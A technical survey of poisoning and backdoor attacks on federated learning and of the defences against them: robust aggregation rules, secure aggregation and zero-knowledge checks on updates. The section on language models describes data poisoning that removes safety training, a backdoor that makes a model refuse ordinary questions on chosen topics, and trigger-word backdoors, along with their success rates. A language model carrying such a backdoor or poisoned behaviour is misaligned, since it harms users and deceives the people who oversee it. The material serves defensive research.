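They therefore proposed assuming that at most 0.1% of participants train on corrupted data and at most 0.01% send corrupted updates. They tested these levels on three datasets (handwritten characters, small photographs and shopping records), with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated participants, of whom the server picked 25 to 50 per round. When the server took a plain average of the updates, accuracy on the photographs (CIFAR10) fell from 86.6% to 85.1% under corrupted data and to 82.9% under corrupted updates. On the shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% under corrupted data and to 76.4% under corrupted updates. For the handwriting dataset, FEMNIST, the paper reports a drop of 10 percentage points under corrupted updates in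 its introduction but about 2 in its results section.

At the proposed levels, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point under any of three simple defences. Limiting the length of each update required the least computation and worked about as well as the other two. Limiting how many records each participant may contribute was also effective against flipped labels, because those attacks relied on huge amounts of bad data.

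The results for the plain average look better than they should because they report the highest accuracy the model reached at any time during training. If 0.01% of participants are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it picks a malicious one about once in 200 rounds. One update multiplied by 10²⁰ then ruins the model, but the accuracy it had reached before that round still counts. A server that tests the model after every round and keeps old copies could go back to one of them, but otherwise it could end up deploying the ruined version. The results with a length limit are less affected by this problem, so they are better evidence that large phone systems can resist untargeted attacks.

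In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions for the detection of spam text messages and Android malware. Corrupted data from up to 5% of participants reduced accuracy by at most 0.14%. Corrupted updates from up to 1% of participants reduced it by at most 1.52%, and discarding extreme values cut the drop for spam detection to 0.09%. However, the researchers tested only untargeted attacks. Backdoors are more likely in this setting, because a spammer gains much more from a filter that lets through messages containing a particular phrase than from one that is slightly worse at everything.

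The argument from small percentages also fails for institutions, because in a group of ten hospitals the share of malicious participants is either zero or at least 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept this but consider corrupted updates from institutions unlikely, because contracts bind the institutions and professionals maintain their software. They also found that corrupted data from the institutions' own customers was ineffective even against plain averaging. Experiments on aggregation cannot show whether a hospital or bank could be hacked for months without noticing.

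### Fake participants cost less than compromised ones

The cost argument assumes that an attacker has to take over real devices. But an attacker may be able to create fake participants, for example by running many copies of an app in phone emulators on one computer. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), by Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, compares the two methods and a mixture of both. Houmansadr also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

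Fake participants have no real data, so the attacker does not know what an honest update looks like. In the mixed attack, the attacker therefore compromises a few real participants and trains an image generator on their photographs. The fake participants use the generated images to estimate the average honest update, then send updates that differ from it as much as the server's rule allows. The attack still worked when the attacker had compromised one participant and had no examples of three of the ten classes.

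The costs assume that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that 1% of such devices have the target app. The attacker would therefore have to rent 10,000 devices to get 100 real participants. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 when 10% of participants were malicious, under four rules meant to limit bad updates. The training population began with 1,000 real participants.

| Malicious participants | Cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Length limit |
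|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| 112 fake | $112 | 49.0% | 43.9% | 82.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 33.5% | 29.4% | 48.2% | 49.5% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 33.1% | 27.8% | 34.2% | 41.7% |

Under the median, the mixed attack did almost as much damage as 100 compromised participants for about a ninetieth of the price. Multi-Krum, which keeps updates that lie close together, easily excluded the purely fake participants but not those with generated data. It did badly against the mixed attack even though the server knew exactly how many malicious participants were in each round. Copying the compromised participants' photographs instead of generating new ones was much less effective.

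The damage varied greatly between datasets. On FEMNIST with the median, 10% fake participants lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, and the mixed attack with four compromised participants lowered it by 4.7.

These results do not refute the 2021 argument about Google's keyboard. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that attackers cannot inject large numbers of fake participants into Gboard or Siri, and Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed protection against fake accounts. Larger systems also cost more to attack. At $1 per fake participant, an attacker would need about $111 million to control 10% of a system with a billion real phones. The results matter most for smaller systems with open registration, such as a traffic app that trains on images from a thousand roadside cameras. The designer of such a system should work out what it costs to register one more participant before choosing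 an aggregation rule.

### Poisoning a shared language model

Most of this dispute was about the overall accuracy of fairly small models. An attacker can have more specific goals in federated fine-tuning of language models, where perhaps ten organisations adapt a large model with their own example conversations.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) described the first attack on the safety training of a model tuned on instructions through federated learning in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. Three of ten participants trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, either taken from public datasets or written by another model. When the tuned model was given harmful requests, the share of its responses that a judging model rated safe fell from 66% to 26% with public data and to 11% with generated data. The tuned model's helpfulness score hardly changed.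 Safety ratings dropped similarly with 50 and 100 participants, 30% of them malicious.

Six robust aggregation rules made little difference. With public data, the best of them raised the safety score by two points. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious participants teach the model much the same skill, answering in detail instead of refusing, so their updates look alike. The set-up also limited the rules, because the server picked only three of the ten participants each round. In about 18% of rounds, at least two of those three were malicious, so no rule that relies on an honest majority could be expected to work. Fine-tuning the attacked model afterwards on 1,000 safe examples was more successful, raising the score to 84%, above its level without an attack.

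Newer models are no less vulnerable. In *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76% to 21% when 20% of participants were malicious, and to 15% when 30% were. Seven standard rules left the score between 11% and 21% when 30% were malicious. But malicious updates were easier to distinguish from honest ones than the earlier study suggested. A simple classifier, trained beforehand on labelled examples of both, separated them well enough to restore the score to between 66% and 77%. The attack can therefore be detected, at least by someone who has seen similar attacks before and can examine each update separately.

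An attacker can also make a model refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), one participant in ten trained on polite refusals to answer ordinary questions about a chosen group or topic, such as men, lawyers or the US Democratic Party. The shared model then refused 59% of questions on the chosen topics and fewer than 10% of those on others. When the attacker also altered the training program to give refusals more weight, the refusal rate on the chosen topics rose to 66%, so corrupting the data alone achieved most of the effect. The attack got past robust rules including Multi-Krum, probably because a safety-trained model already refuses some requests, and extending this behaviour to a new topic takes only a small change. Standard safety tests also miss the attack because they look for harmful answers, not unnecessary refusals.

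A backdoor can be introduced without a malicious participant. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assumed that ten honest participants had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public sources. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a meaningless string such as "cf". When 2% of everyone's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time, and at 10% it worked 93% to nearly 100% of the time. Accuracy on normal questions fell only slightly.

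The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the poison was spread. At a fixed poisoning ratio of 10%, it was below 1% when one participant in ten was affected and above 60% when four in ten were. Two of the three defences tested kept the success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants were affected, and failed beyond that. Comparing participants with one another cannot reveal a fault that most of them share, so someone has to check the data where it is stored. *ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes such a check, on the premise that one participant's data alone may not be enough to identify the poison.

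These studies weaken the case for ignoring poisoning in small federations. The finding that corrupted data is harmless to institutions was about overall accuracy, and it does not extend to a narrow change in what a language model will answer. An attacker also doesn't need to hack an institution such as a bank, since Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that planting poisoned examples in public data costs no more than $100. The studies leave the evidence for keyboards on a billion phones largely unchanged, because most of their experiments had ten participants and none had a malicious share below 1%.

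Percentages may be the wrong measure. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites research in which poisoning a language model took nearly the same number of documents regardless of the training set's size. If that also holds when a server averages updates from many participants, a larger federation would dilute an attack less than its size suggests. The Zhao experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, because poison confined to one participant had almost no effect. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still described the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

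### How long a backdoor lasts

Later honest updates may erase a backdoor planted by a phone that takes part only once. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in a system where the model's owner assigns each training step to one trainer. The paper measures a backdoor's durability by the number of consecutive honest steps it takes for the backdoor's success rate to drop below a chosen threshold.

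Fading can make an attack far slower. Suppose a backdoor needs three malicious steps and the owner picks a malicious trainer 10% of the time. The backdoor takes 30 steps on average if honest steps do not undo the attacker's progress, but about 1,110 if every honest step erases it, because the three malicious steps must then come in a row. Seddik and colleagues drove the attack's success rate towards zero by also checking 10% of the steps and picking trainers less often after they failed a check.

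Their proof assumes that the attacker does not know when training will end, because an attacker who knew could wait and poison the last few steps. The checks also require the owner to verify a trainer's work, which is not straightforward when the data is private. In federated averaging, a participant with poisoned records may return in every round and renew the backdoor before it fades. A test for backdoors should therefore use the final model, after the last update that any participant could have influenced.

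## Robust aggregation: limiting bad updates by inspecting each one

A server can reduce the damage during training by replacing the plain average with a rule whose result a minority of bad updates can move only a limited distance. Suppose five participants each send one number: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −50. The first four, from honest participants, average 1.05, but the mean of all five is −9.16. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. The trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, is also 1.0. Both stay between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the fifth participant sends.

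### Five rules and their costs

Real updates have d coordinates, one per model parameter. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately, and the trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Because it minimizes the sum of distances rather than squared distances, a distant update pulls on it no harder than a nearby one.

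Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, the updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, while −50 scores above 5,000.

Allouah and colleagues introduced smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which evaluates updates in groups instead of individually. For every possible group of n − f updates, the server computes the variance in the direction where that group varies most, which is the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix. It then averages the group for which this variance is smallest. In the example, SMEA drops −50 and returns 1.05, exactly the average of the honest updates. It is mainly useful against bad updates that lie at an ordinary distance but all in the same direction, and so stand out only as a group.

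Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, list the computing costs of the first four rules below.

| Rule | Server's work per round, up to a constant factor | Needs to know f? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | nd | No |
| Trimmed mean | nd log n | Yes |
| Geometric median, to within an error a | nd + d/a² | No |
| Krum | n²d | Yes |
| SMEA | d³ for each possible group | Yes |

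SMEA is practical only for small federations. With ten participants, two of them malicious, the server has 45 possible groups to check, but with 100 participants, ten of them malicious, it has about 17 trillion. The d³ factor is less of an obstacle for ten hospitals, because the server can compute the same eigenvalue from a small table of inner products between the updates.

For larger groups, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, propose a faster rule, CAF. It first gives every update full weight. It then finds the direction of greatest variance, reduces the weight of updates that lie far out along it, and repeats this at most 2f times. It returns the weighted average from the step where this variance was lowest. CAF matches SMEA's guarantee up to a constant factor and takes about f·n·d·log d operations.

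Three of the rules need f as an input. If the server guesses too low, malicious updates can still affect the result. For example, if two of the five participants send −50 and the server trims only one value from each end, the result is about −16. If it guesses too high, it discards honest updates. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, know of no single rule that suits every situation.

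### A common measure of robustness

An absurd value such as −50 is easy to handle. If the fifth participant sends 0.85 instead, SMEA discards the honest 1.2 because the other four numbers are closer together. It then returns 0.96, which is further from the honest average than the 1.0 that the median returns. A fair comparison of rules therefore has to cover every possible attack.

Allouah and colleagues do this with a definition called (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F satisfies it if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f of them,

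‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · λ_max(S)

Here x̄_S is the group's average and λ_max(S) is the largest eigenvalue of its covariance. The bound must hold for every group because any of them could be the honest one. A small κ means the result stays close to the honest average relative to how much the honest updates vary. When n is well above 2f, SMEA achieves a κ of order f/n.

*Fixing by Mixing* uses a weaker version of the definition, which replaces the largest eigenvalue with the total variance over all coordinates. Under it, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit when n is well above 2f. The bounds for the median, the geometric median and Krum stay around 1 even when only 1% of participants are malicious.

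The choice of version matters because the total variance can be up to d times the largest eigenvalue. If 100 honest updates vary independently with variance 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates, their total variance is about 10,000, but the largest eigenvalue is only about 120. With κ = 0.1, the weaker version lets the result be up to 32 away from the honest average, and the stronger one up to 3.5. The difference is smaller in small federations, because k updates can vary in at most k − 1 directions. With eight honest hospitals, the stronger version shrinks the bound on the squared error by at most a factor of seven, however large the model is.

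### The error that honest disagreement leaves

The requirement that fewer than half the participants be malicious follows from the definition. If f = 2 and two of four participants send 0 while the other two send 1, the two zeros could be the honest group. They have no variance, so the rule must return 0, but by the same reasoning the two ones require it to return 1.

A milder form of this conflict remains when attackers are a minority. Suppose two of ten hospitals send 1, eight send 0, and two of the ten are known to be malicious. If the attackers are the two that sent 1, the honest average is 0. If they are two of the eight that sent 0, the honest average is 2/8 = 0.25. Any estimate of the honest average is off by at least 0.125 in one of these cases. More rounds do not help if the hospitals keep sending the same values.

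In general, this argument gives a squared error of at least f/(4(n − 2f)) times G², where G measures how much the honest gradients differ. When few participants are malicious, this is of order (f/n)G². *Fixing by Mixing* proves a matching upper bound for training with full gradients. After T rounds, the squared length of the average honest gradient, which would be zero at an optimum, is at most

4κG² + C/T

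where C depends on the model's error function and starting point. More training shrinks the second term but not the first. With κ of order f/n, the first term matches the unavoidable error up to a constant. To reduce it further, a designer has to admit fewer attackers or bring together participants whose data are more alike.

Even this result assumes that G is finite, which is not true for ordinary linear regression. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two honest participants whose gradients are θ and 0, so their disagreement grows without limit as θ does. The paper therefore allows the squared disagreement to be as large as G² + B² times the squared length of the average honest gradient. In the worst case, training then breaks down once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²), so keeping attackers below half is necessary but not always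 enough. This threshold is a third for B = 1 and a sixth for B = 2.

### Using history and mixing updates

Participants usually compute gradients on small random batches, so even honest participants with similar data send updates that vary from round to round. An attacker can hide a small push within this variation and repeat it every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this attack can cause a permanent error in any method that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. That includes all five rules when they use only the current round's gradients.

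Momentum is their remedy. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

new average = β · old average + (1 − β) · new gradient

With β = 0.9 and a model that changes slowly, momentum reduces the standard deviation of the random variation to about 23% of its original size but does not shrink a constant push. A push of one standard deviation, which is easy to hide in one round, then equals more than four of the reduced standard deviations. But momentum works only if the same participants are malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if the attackers can change every round, no method avoids the permanent error. Momentum therefore suits a fixed group of hospitals better than phones, where the participants change between rounds.

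Momentum also does not reduce lasting differences between participants' data. To limit their effect, the server can mix updates before applying an aggregation rule. In bucketing, it shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s and averages each group. This cuts the variance between inputs by a factor of s, but the share of corrupted inputs can be s times higher. With 17 participants in buckets of two, four attackers can corrupt four of the nine buckets, one short of a majority.

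Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids this reliance on chance by replacing each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the opening example, all four honest numbers become 1.05 and −50 becomes −11.75, so the median equals the honest average. With the subtler value of 0.85, mixing moves the median further from the honest average, from 1.0 to 0.96. The worst-case guarantee still improves. If a rule has coefficient κ under the weaker definition, mixing first brings it to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which is of order f/n for all the standard rules. Mixing takes about as much computation as Krum.

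*Fixing by Mixing* tested these combinations, together with momentum, on handwritten digits. Four of 17 participants were malicious, and the honest ones had very different data from one another. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without attackers, a plain average reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
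| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing helped every rule, but the best combination still lost 19 percentage points of accuracy on an easy task. These figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, so the final models may have been worse. The trimmed mean did badly without mixing despite its nearly optimal κ, which suggests that worst-case guarantees are a poor guide for choosing between rules.

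### Honest participants who look like outliers

A robust rule can do harm even when nobody attacks. If just over half the participants send 1 and the rest send −1, the true average is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return 1. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained digit classifiers with 20 honest participants whose data differed, on a dataset where some digits were much rarer than others. A plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. The three robust rules had learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest, and a medical model trained this way could ignore rare diseases.

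Attackers can exploit this too. When five of 25 participants copied one honest participant's updates, accuracy fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, while a plain average still reached 92.7%. The copied updates looked ordinary because an honest participant had computed the originals.

The same researchers offer two replies. The first is bucketing, which blends unusual updates with common ones before the rule can discard them. The second is centred clipping, which keeps every participant but limits the influence of each. The server starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result, and computes

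v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server counts an update in full if it is within distance τ of the guess. Otherwise, it shortens the difference between the update and the guess to length τ. This rule reached 98.8% accuracy on the unbalanced digits without attackers and 91.5% against the copying attack. Training can provably reach the exact optimum if heterogeneity is mild or the model is large enough to fit everyone's data. In the second case, all honest gradients approach zero together, so the disagreement that protects an attacker disappears.

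Centred clipping preserves only some of an unusual participant's influence. Suppose that nine general hospitals send 0 and a specialist hospital sends 10. The median is 0, so the specialist has no influence, while the plain average is 1. Centred clipping with v = 0 and τ = 2 returns 0.2. But an attacker who sent 10 in the specialist's place would have the same effect, whatever the value of τ.

### Does robustness prevent learning?

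In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) turn this difficulty into a general objection. Someone who could perfectly tell useful updates from harmful ones could generate candidate updates, keep the useful ones and train a good model alone. A participant who needs the others therefore cannot tell useful updates from harmful ones perfectly.

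For rules based on distance, the conflict lies in the threshold. If the server accepts changes up to a certain size, an attacker can make a change of that size in every round. Raynal and Troncoso tested different thresholds for a clipping rule over 50 rounds of training. At 0.5, the attack made little progress, but the honest participants learned nothing even without an attack. At 5, they learned quickly without an attack, but the attack nearly replaced their models with one whose parameters were all zero.

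Other rules test how an update changes the model's behaviour on records that the evaluator holds. These rules fail when the evaluator's records are too few or too unlike everyone else's. In one experiment, an evaluator with a representative tenth of the data accepted 32% or 37% of harmful updates, depending on the rule, even though nobody was attacking. Accuracy improved when the evaluator had more data, but it then had less to gain from the other participants.

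The argument rules out perfect filtering, but (f, κ)-robustness does not guarantee perfect filtering. In the opening example, the server came within 0.05 of the honest average without any data of its own, because most participants agreed. An attacker's influence also does not have to add up indefinitely, since honest updates pull the model back each round. The bound of 4κG² holds however long the attack lasts. The experiments on distance covered only Multi-Krum, self-centred clipping and a limit on update length, so they provide little evidence about the median or nearest-neighbour mixing.

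The objection is stronger for backdoors. The theoretical bounds concern average performance on honest participants' data, and a good backdoor barely changes that average. Averages can also hide cruder failures. When two of ten participants attacked a diabetes model, its error rate was 32%, the same as the best result in the study that Raynal and Troncoso were reproducing, but it predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Raynal and Troncoso accept that some applications, such as advertising, may tolerate this risk, but not health care. A hospital consortium that uses robust aggregation should at least measure errors separately for each diagnosis.

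### What the server and the participants can still see

These rules do not protect privacy. To compare updates, the server normally needs to see each one in the clear, and gradient inversion requires the same access. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan note that medians and nearest-neighbour searches require heavy computation on encrypted updates, and that hiding the inputs does not make the output private.

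Krum outputs one participant's update unaltered. If the server applies it directly, every participant can work out that update from the change in the model. A plain average would at least mix it with the others.

The median can also depend heavily on one participant. If four participants send 0, 0, 1 and 1, a fifth who switches from 0 to 1 moves the mean by 0.2 but the median by 1, so a server that adds noise to hide that choice would need five times as much for the median. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with single records. It bounds how much changing one honest record can alter the trained model's error on any example. For plain averaging, the bound shrinks as participants contribute more records, but robust aggregation adds a term proportional to √κ that does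 not shrink with more records.

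## Secure aggregation: hiding updates, and checking them unseen

Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, which is all that plain averaging requires. It hides the individual updates, which both robust rules and gradient inversion need.

### How the masks cancel

Suppose three participants hold the numbers 2, 5 and 4. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask: the first and second share 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 6. Within each pair, one participant adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

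- 2 + 7 + 3 = 12
- 5 − 7 + 6 = 4
- 4 − 3 − 6 = −5

The server receives 12, 4 and −5, which sum to the correct total, 11, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real protocols round each parameter to a whole number and calculate modulo a large number, as a clock does modulo 12. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, so it reveals nothing by itself. Each pair of participants agrees on a short key, and both expand it into the same long list of masks, so they don't have to exchange a separate mask for each of a million parameters.

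Phones often drop out mid-round. If the third participant loses its connection before sending −5, the server is left with 12 + 4 = 16, which still contains the masks 3 and 6. Participants therefore split their keys into shares beforehand and give the shares to one another, so that if enough participants remain, they can rebuild the missing masks.

A dishonest server could abuse this by pretending, after it receives −5, that the third participant had dropped out, then collecting the masks 3 and 6 and working out the 4. The usual remedy is for each participant to add another mask that it generates alone. The others help the server remove either a participant's private mask or its shared masks, but never both. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds signed evidence of who was included, which makes it harder for the server to lie about dropouts.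 The protocol still assumes that everyone registered their keys honestly.

### What the sum leaves open

If the third participant enters 400 instead of 4, the sum is 407. The server may notice that something is wrong, but it cannot tell who caused it, because all three masked values, taken modulo a large number, look equally random. A participant can also ruin the sum by subtracting the wrong mask. The original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct result, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues point out in *RoFL* (2021).

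The sum can also reveal private data. Participants have recovered one another's sentences from an averaged update, and a server can compare sums from different rounds. Suppose the third participant sits out the next round and the other two updates hardly change. The sum falls from 11 to 7, so the missing update was about 4. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites research showing that a server can infer participants' data this way over many rounds unless it chooses each round's participants carefully.

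A malicious server has more direct methods. It can group one real participant with invented ones, then subtract their known updates from the total to reveal the real participant's update. It can also send one victim a different model from everyone else's, as in the attack on fine-tuning described earlier. To counter this second attack, Ma and colleagues suggest that each participant send a short fingerprint of the model it received to a committee of other participants, which excludes anyone whose fingerprint differs from the majority's.

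### Proving that a hidden update is short

The server can use two cryptographic tools to check an update without seeing it. A commitment binds a participant to a number without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the server verify that the committed numbers satisfy some condition, and reveals nothing else. The condition is usually an upper bound B on the update's norm, or length.

Ma and colleagues prove the bound using the theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the bound on length is 5 and the update is (3, 1, 2), whose squared length is 14. The difference 25 − 14 = 11 equals 3² + 1² + 1² + 0², so the participant commits to 3, 1, 1 and 0 and proves that their squares and those of the update's entries add up to 25. If the update were longer than 5, the difference would be negative and could not be a sum of four squares.

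Modular arithmetic can let an oversized update pass the same bound. Modulo 101, for example, a participant whose update is the single number 10 could pass, because 10² + 5² + 1² = 126, which equals 25 modulo 101. The real protocol therefore calculates modulo a 253-bit prime and requires an additional, rougher proof that no entry is large enough to wrap around.

RoFL was an early system of this kind. For a model with 262,000 parameters, each participant had to upload 75 MB per round, 72 times as much as without protection. Lycklama and colleagues reduced the computation by letting the server check only some of the parameters, which it picks after the participant has committed to all of them. If an attack needs at least 0.5% of the parameters to exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 at random will miss it about once in a hundred million times. This cut the participant's computation from 154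 seconds to 9. The method works for a limit on each parameter but not for a limit on the update's total length, which a single very large unchecked parameter can exceed.

RoFL can detect masks that don't cancel, but it must then abandon the round, so a cheating participant can hold up training. Armadillo removes the cheater and keeps the round:

1. Each participant encrypts its update with a fresh key of 256 numbers and sends it to the server, with proofs that the encryption is correct and the update is short.
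2. It splits the key into shares for a committee of 512 participants. A committee member who receives a bad share can prove this to the server, which then drops the sender.
3. The server adds up the encrypted updates. The result is an encryption of the sum, and the matching key is the sum of all the keys.
4. Each committee member adds up the shares it holds and returns the total. From these totals the server rebuilds the summed key, which decrypts only the sum.

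| | RoFL | Armadillo, smallest test | Armadillo, largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 262,000 | about 1,000 | about 16,000 |
| Upload per participant | 75 MB | 166 KB | 660 KB |
| Compared with no protection (4 bytes per parameter) | 72 times | about 50 times | about 10 times |
| Participant's computing time | 157 s (514 s on a weak machine) | 1.1 s | 15 s |
| Server's added time per participant | 19–20 s | 3 ms | 15 ms |

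The two teams used different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable. Armadillo clearly saves traffic and work for the server. It also needs only three message exchanges, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust, the best earlier protocol that can remove cheaters. In simulations with 1,000 participants, an aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Waiting for slow devices took up most of that time.

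Producing the proofs is still slow. At the rate measured for 16,000 parameters, the proofs for a model with 262,000 would take one core of a recent Apple processor about four minutes per round. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models on phones and similar devices, and say that large language models are out of its scope.

Armadillo assumes that the server follows the protocol, though the server may snoop and collude with some participants. The standard settings allow for up to 5% malicious participants and 5% dropouts. A server that cheats could attach a false commitment to an honest participant's share, provoking a complaint that reveals the share. According to Ma and colleagues, RoFL and one version of ACORN claim privacy even against a cheating server, but no published proof covers their input checks.

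### Newer proofs, and one that failed

The proofs in RoFL and Armadillo depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, but a large quantum computer could compute them. Several systems from 2026 therefore use lattice problems, which researchers believe are hard for quantum computers too. Proving a tight bound on an update's length is more difficult with lattices. *TAPAS* (2026) explains that standard lattice proofs have slack that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With a million parameters the slack is around 1,000, so a participant might pass a check for length 1 with an update hundreds of times longer. TAPAS introduces its own proof system to address this.

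*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning with Lattice-Based Hybrid Encryption for Quantum-Resilient Medical AI* (2026) has a similar gap. Honest participants nearly always pass its check, but the check reliably rejects only updates that are far too long.

*TAPAS* reports that the proofs in LZKSA, another lattice scheme, are neither sound nor zero-knowledge, so a participant could pass the check with an invalid update, and an honest participant's proof could leak information. Five months later, *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) still used LZKSA for its input checks. Anyone judging a system with "zero-knowledge validation" should find out which proof it uses and whether other cryptographers have examined it.

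### Short updates can still do harm

Even a perfect proof of an update's length doesn't restrict its direction, so an attacker can send updates of the permitted length that push the model the same way every round.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much damage this allows, using models that recognised handwritten digits and small photographs. Without a bound on update length, one participant could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A bound stopped that attack completely. They recommend setting the bound at 1.5 times the median length of the participants' updates, because honest participants' updates shrink during training and a fixed bound would become too loose.

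An attacker who took part in every round could be harder to stop, depending on the target. Attempts to make the model misread ordinary sevens as ones, or green cars as birds, succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when the targets were sevens with a crossbar, as many Europeans write them, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. For photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker wanted labelled as trucks, reaching that rate took 500 rounds. Few honest participants have such images, so their updates do little to correct the model. An attacker can also make ordinary inputs rare by adding a small pattern of pixels, which made backdoors that had failed on the plain images much more successful.

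In these tests, attackers who only corrupted their data did nearly as well on some targets as those who wrote their updates directly. A norm bound mostly removes the advantage of sending arbitrary updates. It does not stop attacks such as the one on the safety training of language models, where malicious updates look much like honest ones.

Lycklama and colleagues consider persistent attacks unlikely on phones, because an attacker would have to control more than 1% of the devices to be picked often enough. This argument is convincing for a keyboard app but not for a small consortium.

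### Proving more than length

Participants can prove more complicated statements about their updates. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for FLTrust, a rule in which the server computes a reference update from its own small, clean dataset. Each participant's weight in the average is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. In ByzSFL, participants calculate their own weights and prove in zero knowledge that they did so correctly. This is about 100 times faster than earlier methods, in which the server did the calculation on encrypted updates.

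The server's clean data must resemble the participants' data, or honest updates will lose weight. The rule is also permissive. An update at 60 degrees to the reference still gets half weight, although its component at right angles to the reference is 87% of its length. Since participants need the reference to compute their weights, an attacker knows in advance which directions will be accepted. BadSampler, the attack that trains on genuine but unhelpfully chosen records, reduced accuracy under FLTrust even without encryption.

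Some "verifiable" systems check the server's work. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server proves that it removed outliers by the published rule. Outsiders can check the proof within minutes without learning which updates were rejected. But the server sees every update in the clear, so the proof protects participants against tampering with the result but doesn't stop the server from trying to learn about their data.

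### Splitting each update between servers

With two servers, participants can hide their updates without masks that have to cancel. Each participant splits its update into two shares, each random by itself, and sends one to each server. For example, a participant holding 2 sends 9 to the first server and −7 to the second. Another holding 5 sends −4 and 9, and a third holding 4 sends 13 and −9. The servers' totals are 18 and −7, which add up to 11, the sum of the three updates.

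The servers can also multiply and compare the hidden numbers by exchanging further messages, so in principle they can compute any robust rule. Some rules require far more computation than others. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that a program working on hidden values must not reveal anything through the steps it takes, so even comparing two numbers takes as long as the hardest case. With 100 participants and a million parameters, the median requires ranking 100 hidden values a million times. Krum requires many multiplications, but it compares only the 4,950 distances between pairs of updates, however large the model is. This may be why two of the systems Lesaignoux and colleagues list, BREA and ByzSecAgg, use rules similar to Multi-Krum.

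TAPAS reduces the traffic. One of the two shares is random, so a participant can send one server a short seed to generate it. For a model with 100 million parameters, that server receives a few bytes per participant instead of a full-length update.

Participants have to trust that the servers do not collude, because anyone with both shares of an update can add them to recover it. If the same company owns both servers, a promise not to collude means little. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with industry that organisations have struggled to set up non-colluding servers, even with an outside non-profit running one of them. This should be easier for a consortium, where two hospitals with separate management could each run a server.

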